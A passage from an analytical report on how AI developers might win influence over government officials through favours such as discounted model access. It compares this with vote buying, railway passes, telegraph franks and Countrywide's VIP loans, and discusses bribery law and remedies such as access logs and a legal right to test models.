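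A later study of the sugar industry, *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2022), reached the opposite conclusion. It compared two votes on similar proposals to cut support for sugar producers. The first proposal failed by 206 to 221 in 2013. The industry then raised its donations to sitting members by more than half, after inflation, and the second failed by 137 to 278 in 2018. The study looked at the 93 districts whose vote had changed, so features of a district that stayed the same could be ruled out as explanations. It estimated that a member who received nothing from the industry had about a 75 percent chance of voting for the cuts, and one who received $15,500 had about a 20 percent chance.

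Grier and colleagues call this a causal effect, but their method can't fully rule out that some members came to favour the industry first and attracted its money afterwards. In 32 of the districts, a new member had replaced one who voted for the cuts, and donations there rose by around 300 percent. The industry may have won those newcomers over, or it may have given to those who were already friendly. However, the result also held among members who had served throughout and changed their own votes, which makes the causal claim harder to dismiss.

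Both studies needed hundreds of politicians and votes on comparable questions. Lutnick imposed his licence requirement on Anthropic once and lifted it once, so there is no set of decisions to average. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Stream of Benefits Theory of Bribery Doesn't Criminalize Ordinary Politics* explains that American prosecutors can avoid part of this difficulty by proving a course of favours without matching each one to an act. However, they still have to show an exchange.

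### When the official is about to leave

Seeing everything an official does gives a developer almost no advantage over the Peronists if the official doesn't expect to stay in office for long. In the compliance condition worked out for Stokes's voters, a client accepts a sacrifice of up to *b* · δ*p* / (1 − δ + δ*p*) in return for a favour worth *b*, where δ is the weight the client gives to the next favour and *p* is the chance that the patron catches him if he doesn't comply. If the patron sees everything, *p* is 1 and the fraction simplifies to δ. An official whom a developer always observes, but whose δ is only 0.5, will therefore give up at most 0.5*b*. A more patient voter, with a δ of 0.9, will give up to 0.47*b* even if the party catches him only one time in ten.

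A patient official can have a δ this low if they might leave the job. An official who is as patient as that voter, but has a 56 percent chance of still being in the job when the next favour is due, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5.

The time between favours also matters. Suppose an official has a 60 percent chance of staying for another year. If the developer offers one favour a year, δ can't be higher than 0.6. If it offers one every three months, the official has about an 88 percent chance of still being there for the next, so δ can be almost 0.9. Developers now release new models several times a year, which gives them more chances to reward or disappoint an official than a party has between elections, though each favour may be worth less.

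The bargain is more likely to survive if neither side knows when the official will leave than if the date is fixed. With a fixed date, both know which exchange will be the last. The official has nothing to lose by cheating in that exchange, so the developer has no reason to offer a favour. Because both sides know this, the official has nothing to lose by cheating in the exchange before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, back to the first.

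A company can also reward officials after they leave office. Bronars and Lott recognised that interest groups might give jobs to retired politicians or their children, so they took account of what members and their children did next. A promised job gives an official a reason to comply until the last day in office, but after that the official has no power to punish a company that breaks its promise. The company's only reason to keep it may be to protect its reputation among other officials.

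An agency outlasts its director, so a developer might try to bargain with the agency rather than the director. The next director would inherit the software and the staff who like it, but that director made no promise and may never learn that anyone else did. The bargain is therefore weak unless staff who know about it remain in charge.

### When the recipient can hit back

Coercion is common in elections, but it usually comes from the patron's side. ACE Project's *Vote Buying* notes that voters in rural Romania needed local authorities' approval for many things, even collecting firewood, which gave the authorities great power over them. A voter has no similar power over a party. But an agency that receives a favour from a developer may control export licences and contracts, and may have the power to investigate the developer.

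This weakens any threat by the developer to stop its favours. The Peronist organiser could cut off a disloyal voter without fear, but a developer that cut off a testing office over a critical report might receive a letter like Lutnick's a week later. If fear of retaliation lets the developer punish only one breach in ten, the effect on the official is the same as if it caught only one in ten, even if it sees every breach. With a δ of 0.5, the largest sacrifice the official will make then falls from 0.5*b* to 0.09*b*.

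Officials can also use their power to demand favours. McChesney (2016), in *Doing Good, Doing Well or Doing…What?*, describes politicians who threaten a measure that would make private property less valuable, negotiate with the owners, and drop the threat once they are paid. Economists call this rent extraction. One example is a company that ran 46 drag beauty contests a year in America between 1959 and 1967, when local laws often banned cross-dressing. Its organiser would meet a town's officials and offer a donation to an unspecified charity, and the town would grant an exemption.

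A bribe is supposed to leave the payer better off than if he had never met the official, whereas extortion only saves him from something worse. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and McChesney cites a legal historian's remark that the same envelope of cash can be both. The organiser of the drag contests got permission to do what the law forbade, which sounds like a bribe, but he might have thought he was paying to be left alone.

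Rent extraction is also hard to prove, because when a threat succeeds, the threatened policy is never enacted. McChesney's best evidence is that American health companies' shares fell when the Clinton administration threatened price controls in 1993, and did not recover when it dropped the plan. McChesney concludes that the companies had already spent the money on fending off the threat. Investors may also have feared that a later government would try again.

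An official with these powers is often better placed than a developer to be the patron. The developer's gifts of software or staff time may then be closer to protection money than to an attempt to gain influence, and the size of the gift won't show which it is.

### One official in place of thousands of voters

A party that has paid 1,000 voters, each with a 60 percent chance of keeping his word, can count on roughly 600 votes. A developer that has done favours for one official, who is equally likely to keep his word, gets either the decision it wants or nothing. If a voter refuses, the party can also pay his neighbour instead, but a developer that needs a licence usually can't apply to a different government.

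The official also has more to give up than a voter. One vote almost never changes the result of an election. *Brokers, voters and clientelism* points out that a voter who sells his vote gains a tangible benefit, while the policy he prefers will win or lose regardless. But if an official who decides alone approves a model she thinks is dangerous, the danger is a direct result of her choice. In the compliance condition, her *c* includes that harm as far as she cares about it, so the favour has to be worth more to her.

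However, a developer that needs only one official does not need brokers, who are expensive and may keep the food meant for voters. It also has fewer secrets to protect. One official is therefore simpler to deal with than many voters, but probably more expensive.

### Why a committee can be cheaper than one official

Some officials do vote, in legislatures, commissions and boards. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes may control a committee at no cost, so bribing three members need not cost more than bribing one.

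The working-paper version, Dal Bó (2004), uses the example of three neighbours who own a green area together. A property developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it. The sale goes through if at least two neighbours vote yes, and each neighbour would then lose the equivalent of $100. The developer privately promises each neighbour $1 for voting yes, plus another $100 if that vote is decisive. The table shows what one neighbour ends up with, depending on how the other two vote.

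| Other neighbours voting yes | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1, because the plan fails and he keeps the token sum |
| One | $0 | $1, because his vote is decisive and the payment covers his loss |
| Both | −$100 | −$99, because the plan passes whatever he does |

He is a dollar better off voting yes in every row. The other two face the same choice, so all three vote yes. The plan passes three to none, so nobody's vote was decisive and nobody collects the extra $100. The buyer pays $3, and the neighbours together lose $297.

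If one neighbour had owned the land, his vote would always have been decisive, and the buyer would have had to pay him a little over $100. A committee costs less to buy because each member can be outvoted and so has only partial control over what happens to him. The lower price also allows worse plans to pass. A buyer who expected to gain only $10 would not pay a single owner $101, but would pay the committee $3 and cause a loss thirty times as large as the gain.

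The trick works for larger committees and for any majority rule short of unanimity. Promising each other to vote no doesn't help the neighbours, since each would still gain a dollar by breaking his promise. They would need a way to punish defectors. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can do this, and that a committee can also protect itself by having the power to switch to unanimity.

Secret voting can defeat the scheme because the buyer no longer knows who voted yes or whose vote was decisive. The buyer can still promise money if the plan passes, but to be confident of winning, the buyer must then make two neighbours want it to pass. That takes a little over $100 each, so the price rises from $3 to about $202. Secrecy is less reliable if the buyer can see the vote totals, because promises can then depend on the margin. However, Dal Bó thinks such schemes would be complicated and would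 need publicity to work.

This seems to be an argument for secret votes in Congress, but legislators answer to constituents, who need to see how they vote. Suppose each committee member would lose a further $50 if constituents saw him vote yes. With public voting, the buyer has to cover that loss for all three members, about $150 in total, but can still avoid paying for the loss from the plan itself. With secret voting, constituents can't tell who is to blame and remove every member if the plan passes. The buyer then has to pay two members $150 each, or about $300, so secrecy is still safer. If the loss from being seen is $250, both methods cost the buyer about $700, and public voting has the advantage that constituents can remove only the guilty members. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless constituents are well informed and exert strong pressure.

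Rasmusen and Ramseyer had earlier found another way legislators might sell their votes cheaply. If voters blame the whole legislature for a bad law, a member who expects the others to pass it will suffer whether or not he joins them, so he may as well take a small bribe. In the 1790s, several Georgia legislators took about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of state land for far less than it was worth. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. In Rasmusen and Ramseyer's model, the members may also all refuse, since each may turn down the bribe if he expects the others to. Dal Bó's buyer removes that possibility by making a yes vote better for each member whatever the others do.

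There is little direct evidence that anyone buys committees in this way. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* takes an example from the trial of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. That would have made each juror feel that his own vote mattered less. Dal Bó also offers the model as an explanation for why interest groups seem to receive favours worth thousands of times what they spend on politics. But if Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help their allies, much of that spending was never meant to buy votes, and the gap between spending and favours needs less explanation.

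For AI companies, the result is most relevant to laws that Congress would have to vote on, such as pre-emption. A company would need to make detailed and probably illegal promises to many members, and persuade them that it would pay. Rivals and campaign groups could make counter-offers, and unless joining in costs them something, the company could no longer buy votes for free as it does in the basic model. The approvals and licences of 2026 mostly depended on one senior official or a few, so companies could not have used this method to reduce the cost of influence.

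### Selling a vote and selling a decision

In bribery, members of the public try to influence officials, and in vote buying, candidates try to influence the public. Brooks argues in *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises* that both have the same structure, because in each someone offers a benefit in return for influence that may pervert a public decision. If so, the objections to one should apply to the other.

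The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* draws on the legal scholar Richard Hasen to set out three common objections to vote buying. The first is that poor people are more likely to sell their votes, so policy will favour the rich. The second is that buyers will use the votes to enrich themselves at society's expense. The third is that votes belong to the community, so individuals have no right to sell them. *Brokers, voters and clientelism* develops the first objection. A poor voter who accepts a bag of rice gives up the chance to press for policies such as a more generous welfare state, so politicians can ignore what poor voters want.

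Vote markets have a few defenders. The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks whether a trade is wrong depends on how the seller votes, since paying an indifferent person to support women's rights might be a public service. Christopher Freiman observes that bought votes impose burdens on other people, but so do votes won by argument. Still, according to *Vote Markets, Democracy and Relational Egalitarianism*, a large majority of the philosophers who have examined the question think legalising such markets would be wrong, other things being equal.

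These defences are much weaker when the seller is an official. A voter may choose a candidate on a whim, tell nobody why, or not vote at all, but an official is given power for a purpose and owes the public reasons for how she uses it. She does her job if she approves an AI model because of a good argument, but not if she approves it because of a payment, even if the approval was correct.

McChesney makes an argument parallel to Brennan's, that a "good bribe" might get an official to do what she should have done anyway. The immediate result could well be better than a wrong decision. But the official has charged for something the public was already entitled to, and she has a reason to delay the next correct decision until someone pays for that too.

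The law is less consistent than this suggests. Hellman (2017), in *A Theory of Bribery*, proposes that a trade for an official act is bribery only if the thing given comes from outside politics. On this view, a legislator who sells a vote for money commits bribery, but one who swaps it for a colleague's vote does not. Access to an AI model, like money, comes from outside politics. The case is harder when an agency uses the model for its public duties, because the official receives nothing for personal use.

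Governments make a similar trade when they offer other states material benefits for their votes in international institutions, a practice Lockwood (2013) examines in *International Vote Buying*. This is legal and fairly routine, although within a country it would count as bribery or election fraud. The benefit goes to the state that sells its vote, much as a cheap licence goes to an agency. But in both cases the decision also affects people who receive none of the benefit, such as those harmed by an untested model.

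Scruples and the fear of prosecution should make officials less willing to trade. Rasmusen and Ramseyer add that both also raise the price of a bribe, because an official who dislikes corruption needs more money to overcome that. A favour to an agency may avoid much of this reluctance. An official who would refuse a cash bribe can accept a useful tool for her staff, and be helpful in return, with a clear conscience.

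### Whether the differences are only of degree

One reply is that contingency makes an exchange patronage, and that everything else only makes the exchange easier or harder. Brooks describes candidates who give a voter one shoe before the election and the other afterwards. A company that gave an official half a favour before a decision and half after it would be doing the same thing.

For one patron and one client, the reply is largely right. Visibility, turnover and scruples each raise or lower numbers in the compliance condition, and their effects can offset each other. Someone who knew only that one client would give up 0.5*b* and another 0.47*b* couldn't tell which was the official.

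But the condition leaves out an official's power to threaten a company that has given her nothing. That power can force the company into an exchange it didn't want, and can make the official the patron. The condition also assumes that each client's choice can be considered separately. That isn't true in Dal Bó's committee, where winning over the same three people costs $3 if the buyer can make payment depend on whether a vote is decisive, and $202 if not. Both offers are "conditional", so using that word for them doesn't explain the difference in price.

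The reply is weakest on ethics. A voter who supports a party out of gratitude for a bag of food, with no condition attached, has done nothing wrong, but an official who lets a company skip a safety test out of gratitude for early access has misused her office, even if the company expected nothing and would never have withdrawn the access. An investigator who found no condition could rule out patronage but would still have good reason to report the official.

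## How were earlier privileges for officials curbed, and would those rules reach AI?

American companies gave officials free or discounted services long before AI was on the market. Railways issued them free passes, Western Union sent their telegrams without charge, and the mortgage lender Countrywide gave them cheaper home loans. Many of the recipients had power over taxes, court cases or laws that mattered to the companies.

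### Railway passes

A railway pass let its holder travel free, usually for a year. Parsons (1906), in *The Heart of the Railroad Problem*, reported that legislators, judges, sheriffs, tax assessors and journalists received them. Members of Congress from eighteen states told Parsons that passes were a regular benefit of the job. In the 1890s a railway auditor estimated that a tenth of American rail travel was free, which cost paying passengers about $33 million a year.

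Railways sometimes stated openly that passes depended on how officials voted or ruled. When an Illinois legislator asked for a new pass, the company reminded him that he had voted against a bill it cared about while holding the last one. It asked whether he knew of any reason "why we should favor you with an annual this year." One year, a railway did not send a pass to a judge who had always received them. Its lawyer asked whether he had recently decided a case against the company. The judge got his pass a few days later, but after he ruled against the railway again, a conductor confiscated it in front of other passengers.

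These stories fit Stokes's model closely. The railway could see every vote and ruling, and because passes expired each year, it could punish a disloyal official by not sending another. However, Parsons was a campaigner and left out most of the names, so nobody can check the individual stories. The railways' gains are even less certain. One railway president reportedly said that giving passes to county auditors saved his company thousands of dollars a year. A former auditor said that another railway paid about $20,000 a year more in tax because it was stingy with passes. Ann Arbor District Library's *Bribing Congressmen*, a newspaper article of the period, noted that Congress had given two railways large sums towards new depots while its members travelled free, but offered no proof that the passes were the reason.

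Some officials used threats to get railway passes. A. B. Stickney, a railway president, told a federal commission that he had once given a sheriff a pass because "he was a power, and I was afraid to refuse him". The president of a larger railway refused the same sheriff. Later that year Stickney visited that railway's offices and found three senior managers absent because the sheriff had put them on a jury for about two weeks.

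Early bans did little. Pennsylvania's constitution forbade passes for anyone except railway staff, yet Parsons had photographs of passes that the Pennsylvania Railroad gave to state legislators between 1903 and 1905. Congress prohibited preferences in interstate travel in 1887, but railways evaded the law by listing favoured passengers as employees. Missouri's governor, Joseph Folk, thought that a badly enforced ban made matters worse, because a legislator who accepted a pass had broken the law and the railway could threaten to expose him.

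Voluntary restraint was no more reliable. The Pennsylvania Railroad announced that, from January 1906, it would give passes only to employees. It then refused passes to politicians in Pittsburgh, where it wanted nothing that year, but sent them to every member of the Ohio legislature.

In June 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which banned free passes for passengers other than railway employees, as Constitutional Law Reporter (2016) summarises it. Some other groups were also exempt, including employees' families, as a 1914 Supreme Court ruling on Justia confirms. The act fined the passenger as well as the railway. It was much easier to enforce than a bribery law, because a prosecutor only had to show that someone outside the permitted groups had travelled free on an interstate journey, and didn't have to prove what the railway wanted in return.

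Because the rule was so simple, it also caught people who had no influence to sell. Erasmus and Annie Mottley were hurt in a train collision in 1871 and gave up their claims in exchange for free travel for life. In 1907 the railway stopped renewing their passes. The couple sued, and the Supreme Court's first opinion in the case, on Leagle, describes the act as forbidding both free passes and any fare other than the published one. In 1911 the Court ruled for the railway.

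### Free telegrams

Telegraph companies issued franks, which let the holder send messages free. In *Western Union's Power* (1897), Walter Clark alleged that Western Union gave franks to every senator and congressman who would accept them, and to every influential official in Washington. Clark was campaigning for the government to run the telegraphs, a reform that Western Union had good reason to oppose.

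Western Union's president, William Orton, told shareholders in the 1870s that the judicious use of franks among public authorities had saved the company many times what the free service cost. The admission was unusual, but Orton did not name an official or a decision. Congress repeatedly considered a government telegraph and never created one. It might have decided the same way without franks, since many members disliked the expense or the idea of government running a business.

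Outsiders could not measure the practice either. When federal investigators asked in 1908 how many messages Western Union carried for free, the company replied that its only record was the messages themselves, which it regularly destroyed.

The Hepburn Act's ban on free railway passes did not cover telegrams. Western Union's main rival, the Postal Telegraph company, still ended most of its franks (the right to send telegrams free) on 1 January 1907, the day the railway ban took effect. In 1910 Congress put telegraph companies under the same regulator as the railways and the same general ban on undue preferences, but companies could still exchange franks with each other and with railways. In 1935 the Federal Communications Commission proposed abolishing nearly all franks, except in emergencies, according to the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1935).

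Congress has kept an exception that is more relevant to AI. *47 U.S.C. § 210*, as published by FindLaw, lets communications carriers give any government agency free service for national defence if they follow the FCC's rules. The FCC's *National defense; free service*, still among its published rules in 2020, requires carriers to report twice a year which agencies they served free and to describe the communications. The FCC's 1997 text specifies that they must also state what the service would have cost.

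### Countrywide's discounted mortgages

Countrywide set up a special loan unit in 1991 for its executives and their friends, known as "Friends of Angelo" after the chief executive, Angelo Mozilo. The programme widened in 1996 and ran until June 2008, according to HousingWire's *Investigation reveals Countrywide VIP program scope and influence*. The fullest account is the House Oversight Committee's *How Countrywide Used Its VIP Loan Program to Influence Washington Policymakers* (2012). The committee's Republican staff wrote it, but it named lawmakers from both parties and a former housing secretary, according to American Banker's *Countrywide Built Web of Influence Through VIP Program*. The committee's *Issa Releases Report on Countrywide VIP Program* gives a total of 29 loans to 12 members of Congress and congressional staff.

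Countrywide's motive is well documented. An earlier Republican staff report, which the committee summarised in *Report Revealing New VIPs Shows How Countrywide Used Mortgage Deals to Buy* (2009), found that employees openly weighed officials' political influence when deciding which perks to offer. A former lobbyist testified that the company sent officials to the VIP unit to make a good impression. Borrowers received papers naming the "VIP Team" as their contact, so they could hardly have missed the special treatment, though they may not have known they were getting a discount.

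There is less evidence that Countrywide got anything in return. The 2012 report argued that it became a trusted adviser to Congress, which consulted it on unfair lending and on reforming Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that bought many of Countrywide's loans (NPR (2012)). This gave Countrywide access, but Congress might have consulted such a large lender anyway. A mortgage is also poorly suited to patronage, because the lender can't easily take back a cheap loan once the borrower has signed, and so has little hold over him until he wants to refinance.

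The inquiry was political. In January 2012 the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2012) questioned how the Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, was handling it and noted that he had called the loans "bribes". The report six months later concluded more cautiously that the company may have "skirted the federal bribery statute", according to WUTC's *Countrywide Gave Lawmakers, Officials Hundreds Of Discount Loans* (2012). The Senate's ethics committee had dismissed complaints against two senators in 2009 but told them they should have been more careful.

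Countrywide's discounts ended without a new rule. The company ran into trouble in the mortgage crisis and agreed in January 2008 to be bought by Bank of America, according to Newsday's *Countrywide won influence in D.C*, and the VIP programme closed that June. In 2012 Congress began requiring its members to disclose the mortgages on their own homes, so voters can now at least find out who the lender is.

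### Bought votes and political jobs

Vote buying in Britain declined partly because it stopped being worth the money. In a close contest in Stafford in 1835, candidates paid £14 a vote. Polling lasted several days and electors voted in alphabetical order, so men whose names began with S or W could charge more than those whose names began with A. *Brokers, voters and clientelism* reports an average of 67 formal complaints of corruption after each British general election between 1832 and 1880, and nine between 1885 and 1900.

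The secret ballot of 1872 came in the middle of this period, but complaints fell much further after Parliament capped campaign spending in 1883. Stokes and her co-writers attribute the decline mainly to industrialisation. Bought votes counted for less as electorates grew, and cost more as voters became richer. Agents found it harder to tell how people had voted. Candidates could reach voters cheaply in print, and party leaders were glad to be rid of agents who overcharged them. Few candidates would have stopped buying votes on their own, since a rival who continued might take the seat, but the 1883 law applied to all of them.

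The United States followed more slowly. Reformers had to win state by state, and party committees with corporate money ran many campaigns at once, so a cap on one candidate's spending achieved little. A party machine in Louisiana was still paying voters a few dollars each in the 1960s. Stokes and her co-writers call their conclusions tentative because they compare only two countries and many things changed at the same time.

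The trade in government jobs declined in a different way. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield, and in 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required competitive examinations for some federal posts and protected employees who refused to give money or work to a party. The act covered only about one job in ten at first, but presidents could extend it to more. Several did so shortly before leaving office, which also protected people they had appointed. Party leaders had their own reasons to support reform. *Brokers, voters and clientelism* notes that presidents hoped it would restore the independence and prestige of their office, though some were merely fighting rivals for control of the jobs.

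Each remedy interfered with a different part of the exchange, which affects how well it would transfer to AI.

| Remedy | What the patron lost | Difficulty in applying it to officials and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Sight of what the client did | The public would lose sight of it too |
| Richer, larger electorate | Clients who were cheap to satisfy | Agencies would need bigger budgets, and there would still be few officials to win over |
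| Merit examinations | Discretion over who got the benefit | Someone has to write fair criteria for access |
| Ban on passes | The favour itself | The same ban could stop safety tests |
| Disclosure | The ability to give favours unnoticed | A public list could expose sensitive work |

Secrecy is the least suitable remedy for officials, because they have to answer to the public, but a narrower form of it might work. A testing office could publish its conclusions without telling the developer which employee wrote the most critical part. The company then couldn't exclude that employee from its next briefing, though it could still punish the whole office.

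### Gifts to people and gifts to agencies

Federal ethics rules generally forbid executive-branch employees to accept gifts from companies that their agency regulates or does business with. An exception allows unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from one source. If a developer gave a federal safety tester a personal subscription worth $20 a month, the tester would pass the annual limit in the third month. Members of Congress and their staff have a similar exception for gifts worth less than $50, but it doesn't cover gifts from companies that employ lobbyists, as the big developers do.

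The rules are based on market value, which is harder to establish for early use of an unreleased model because such use has no list price. An ethics officer would have to estimate the value from a similar product, or treat any personal use as too valuable to accept.

Most of the favours that developers give officials avoid these limits because the agency receives them. Under the ethics rules, something is not a gift to an employee if the government obtained it under a contract or accepted it under a law that lets the agency take gifts. The rules also exclude discounts open to all federal employees. The one-dollar licences, which agencies bought at a published price, were therefore not gifts to the people who used them.

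An agency still needs legal authority to accept something free. For example, the commerce secretary may accept gifts of property that help the department's work. Agencies generally may not accept voluntary services except in emergencies, but they may accept free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment. These rules mainly protect Congress's control over spending, so an agency can follow them and still accept help from a company it regulates without asking whether the company will want something later.

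Treating every benefit to an agency as a personal gift would be a mistake, because officials could then hardly use any discounted software or test any model. But the current distinction between the two doesn't account for officials' reluctance to act against a supplier their staff rely on.

### Bribery law after McDonnell and Snyder

The main federal bribery statute reaches further than the gift rules. It covers an official who corruptly accepts something of value for herself or for "any other person or entity" in return for being influenced in an official act. Courts have read "anything of value" broadly, so access to a restricted model would probably count. Read literally, "any other person or entity" could include the official's own agency. But a prosecutor would have to prove that she acted corruptly, and a jury might not believe that of someone who had only obtained a better tool for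 her staff.

A lesser offence covers gratuities, which are rewards for an official act, whether or not anyone agreed to them beforehand. The official must receive the reward personally, so a benefit to an agency doesn't count. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a gratuity must be linked to a particular official act. A company that gives an official presents only to build goodwill may break the gift rules, but it does not commit this crime.

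The Court narrowed the definition of bribery further in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). A businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's nutritional supplement had given Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, and his wife more than $175,000 in loans and gifts. McDonnell arranged meetings and hosted an event for him. The Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's convictions. It held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power. Setting up a meeting is not enough by itself, but pressing or advising another official to take such a decision can be.

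The table applies that test to things an official might do for an AI developer.

| Return | Is it an official act under *McDonnell*? |
|---|---|
| Awarding a contract | Yes |
| Granting or lifting an export licence requirement | Yes |
| Pressing a colleague to approve an application | Yes |
| Deciding to withhold a critical test report | Probably, because it is a decision on a specific matter |
| Arranging a meeting with a senior official | Not by itself |
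| Praising the company at a public event | Not by itself |

The statute can cover forbearance, because a separate clause applies to officials who accept something of value in return for failing to do their duty. It is weaker on access. If Countrywide's discounts got the company only a chance to be heard in Congress, that would probably not count as an official act today, and neither would the same chance for an AI company.

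*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned state and local officials, who fall under a different federal statute. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought about $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from a local dealer. The dealer later paid him $13,000, which Snyder said was for consulting. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute prohibits bribes but not gratuities paid after the official act. The ruling did not change the gratuity law for federal officials, and states can still punish such payments. But it matters for AI because developers also sell to state and local governments, and states make their own AI laws.

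A rule that separates bribes agreed beforehand from rewards given afterwards is hard to apply to patronage, because in a repeated exchange the reward for one decision also shows the official what to expect for the next. The Illinois legislator understood the railway's letter without any agreement. Prosecutors don't need a written or spoken bargain, since a jury may infer one from what people did, but they do need evidence that a bargain existed, which the Hepburn Act did not require.

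### Equal terms and open criteria

Congress could act against passes fairly easily because railways, as common carriers, already had a common-law duty not to give undue preferences. A common carrier is a business that offers to transport anyone's goods or passengers. AI developers have no such duty and can generally choose their customers. Requiring them to give every agency the same published terms would take a new statute or a clause in the government's contracts.

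A contract clause would be quicker. It could require a developer to offer the same price and usage exemptions to every agency in the same category, and forbid it to withdraw them because of an official's regulatory decision. That would turn a possible favour into a programmatic benefit. But developers might stop offering deep discounts if they had to offer them to all agencies in a category, and an agency with unusual needs would find it harder to negotiate.

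Giving every agency the same access would be reckless for a model with strong hacking abilities. If a developer had to give such a model to every agency or none, it might refuse even safety testers, or give it to offices that cannot keep it secure. The rule would have to set terms by function, with separate terms for safety testers and ordinary users. Railways evaded their ban by calling politicians employees, and a developer could similarly call an influential office a tester. A simple check would be whether the office produces test reports.

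Open selection criteria can limit favouritism in access to AI models, as examinations did in government hiring. Officials or developers would publish who may apply for a restricted model, how they choose among applicants, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. The White House's framework for reviewing models is unpublished, so outsiders have none of this information. Publishing criteria takes time and appeals take longer, which is a serious drawback when defenders need a model before attackers get a similar one. Large companies may also lobby for criteria that suit them. Officials could allow emergency access for a fixed period and publish their reasons afterwards, while keeping the details of security tests secret.

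### A log of access

The FCC's reporting rule offers a model for a log of privileged access. A developer that gave an agency a free or restricted product would record the agency, the type of access, the price others paid and the official who approved it. The log should also record when access ended and why. If railways had kept such a log, anyone could have counted the legislators who lost their passes after voting against the railways' wishes, and compared them with those who voted the railways' way.

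The log would need to include briefings and seconded engineers, or companies would shift to favours it left out. It must also record favours as they are given. Western Union, for example, could not reconstruct its free messages after destroying them.

A log would help an investigator decide where to look, though it would not prove an exchange. It might also discourage a company from punishing an office that had criticised it.

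Publishing the full log at once would be dangerous, because a list of offices with a powerful hacking model would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets. Agencies might also turn down useful access to avoid bad publicity. Congressional committees and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could see the full log immediately, and the public could get a less detailed version some months later. That would protect security better than full publication, but voters would have to rely on watchdogs who may be under political pressure.

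### Staff and a right to test

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI work independently, and strengthening transparency and ethics requirements. Expertise weakens patronage by making the developer's help less valuable to officials. Under the compliance condition, an official with a δ of 0.9 whom the developer always observes will sacrifice up to 9 for help worth 10. If her own engineers can do most of the work, so that the developer's help is worth only 4, she will sacrifice at most 3.6.

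The government would have to fund those engineers every year and probably pay them much more than other officials. Some would leave for the companies they had been testing, or hope to. Outside experts with independent funding could check the government's work, but their funders would need to stay independent too.

Banning free railway passes for legislators took away nothing the public needed, but a similar ban on access to unreleased AI models would be harmful. Someone outside the company needs to examine a dangerous model before release, and even a government's in-house staff would still need access to do that.

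A legal right to test would deal with this better. If developers had to give a designated office access to certain models before release, they could not withdraw that access after a critical report, so it would no longer be a favour. Congress would have to define which models the law covers, and the office would need strong security because a leak could give a powerful model to people who would misuse it. Developers might also do only the minimum the law required, and testers could lose the help they sometimes get now from the company's engineers.

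Compulsory access could also give officials a new way to demand favours, as the sheriff did with his jury list. If an office can delay a release until it finishes testing, every developer has a reason to grant them. Congress could limit that power by letting the developer release the model after a set deadline unless another office orders it to wait and publishes its reasons. A short deadline would make it harder to extract favours, but testers might miss a danger that takes longer to find.
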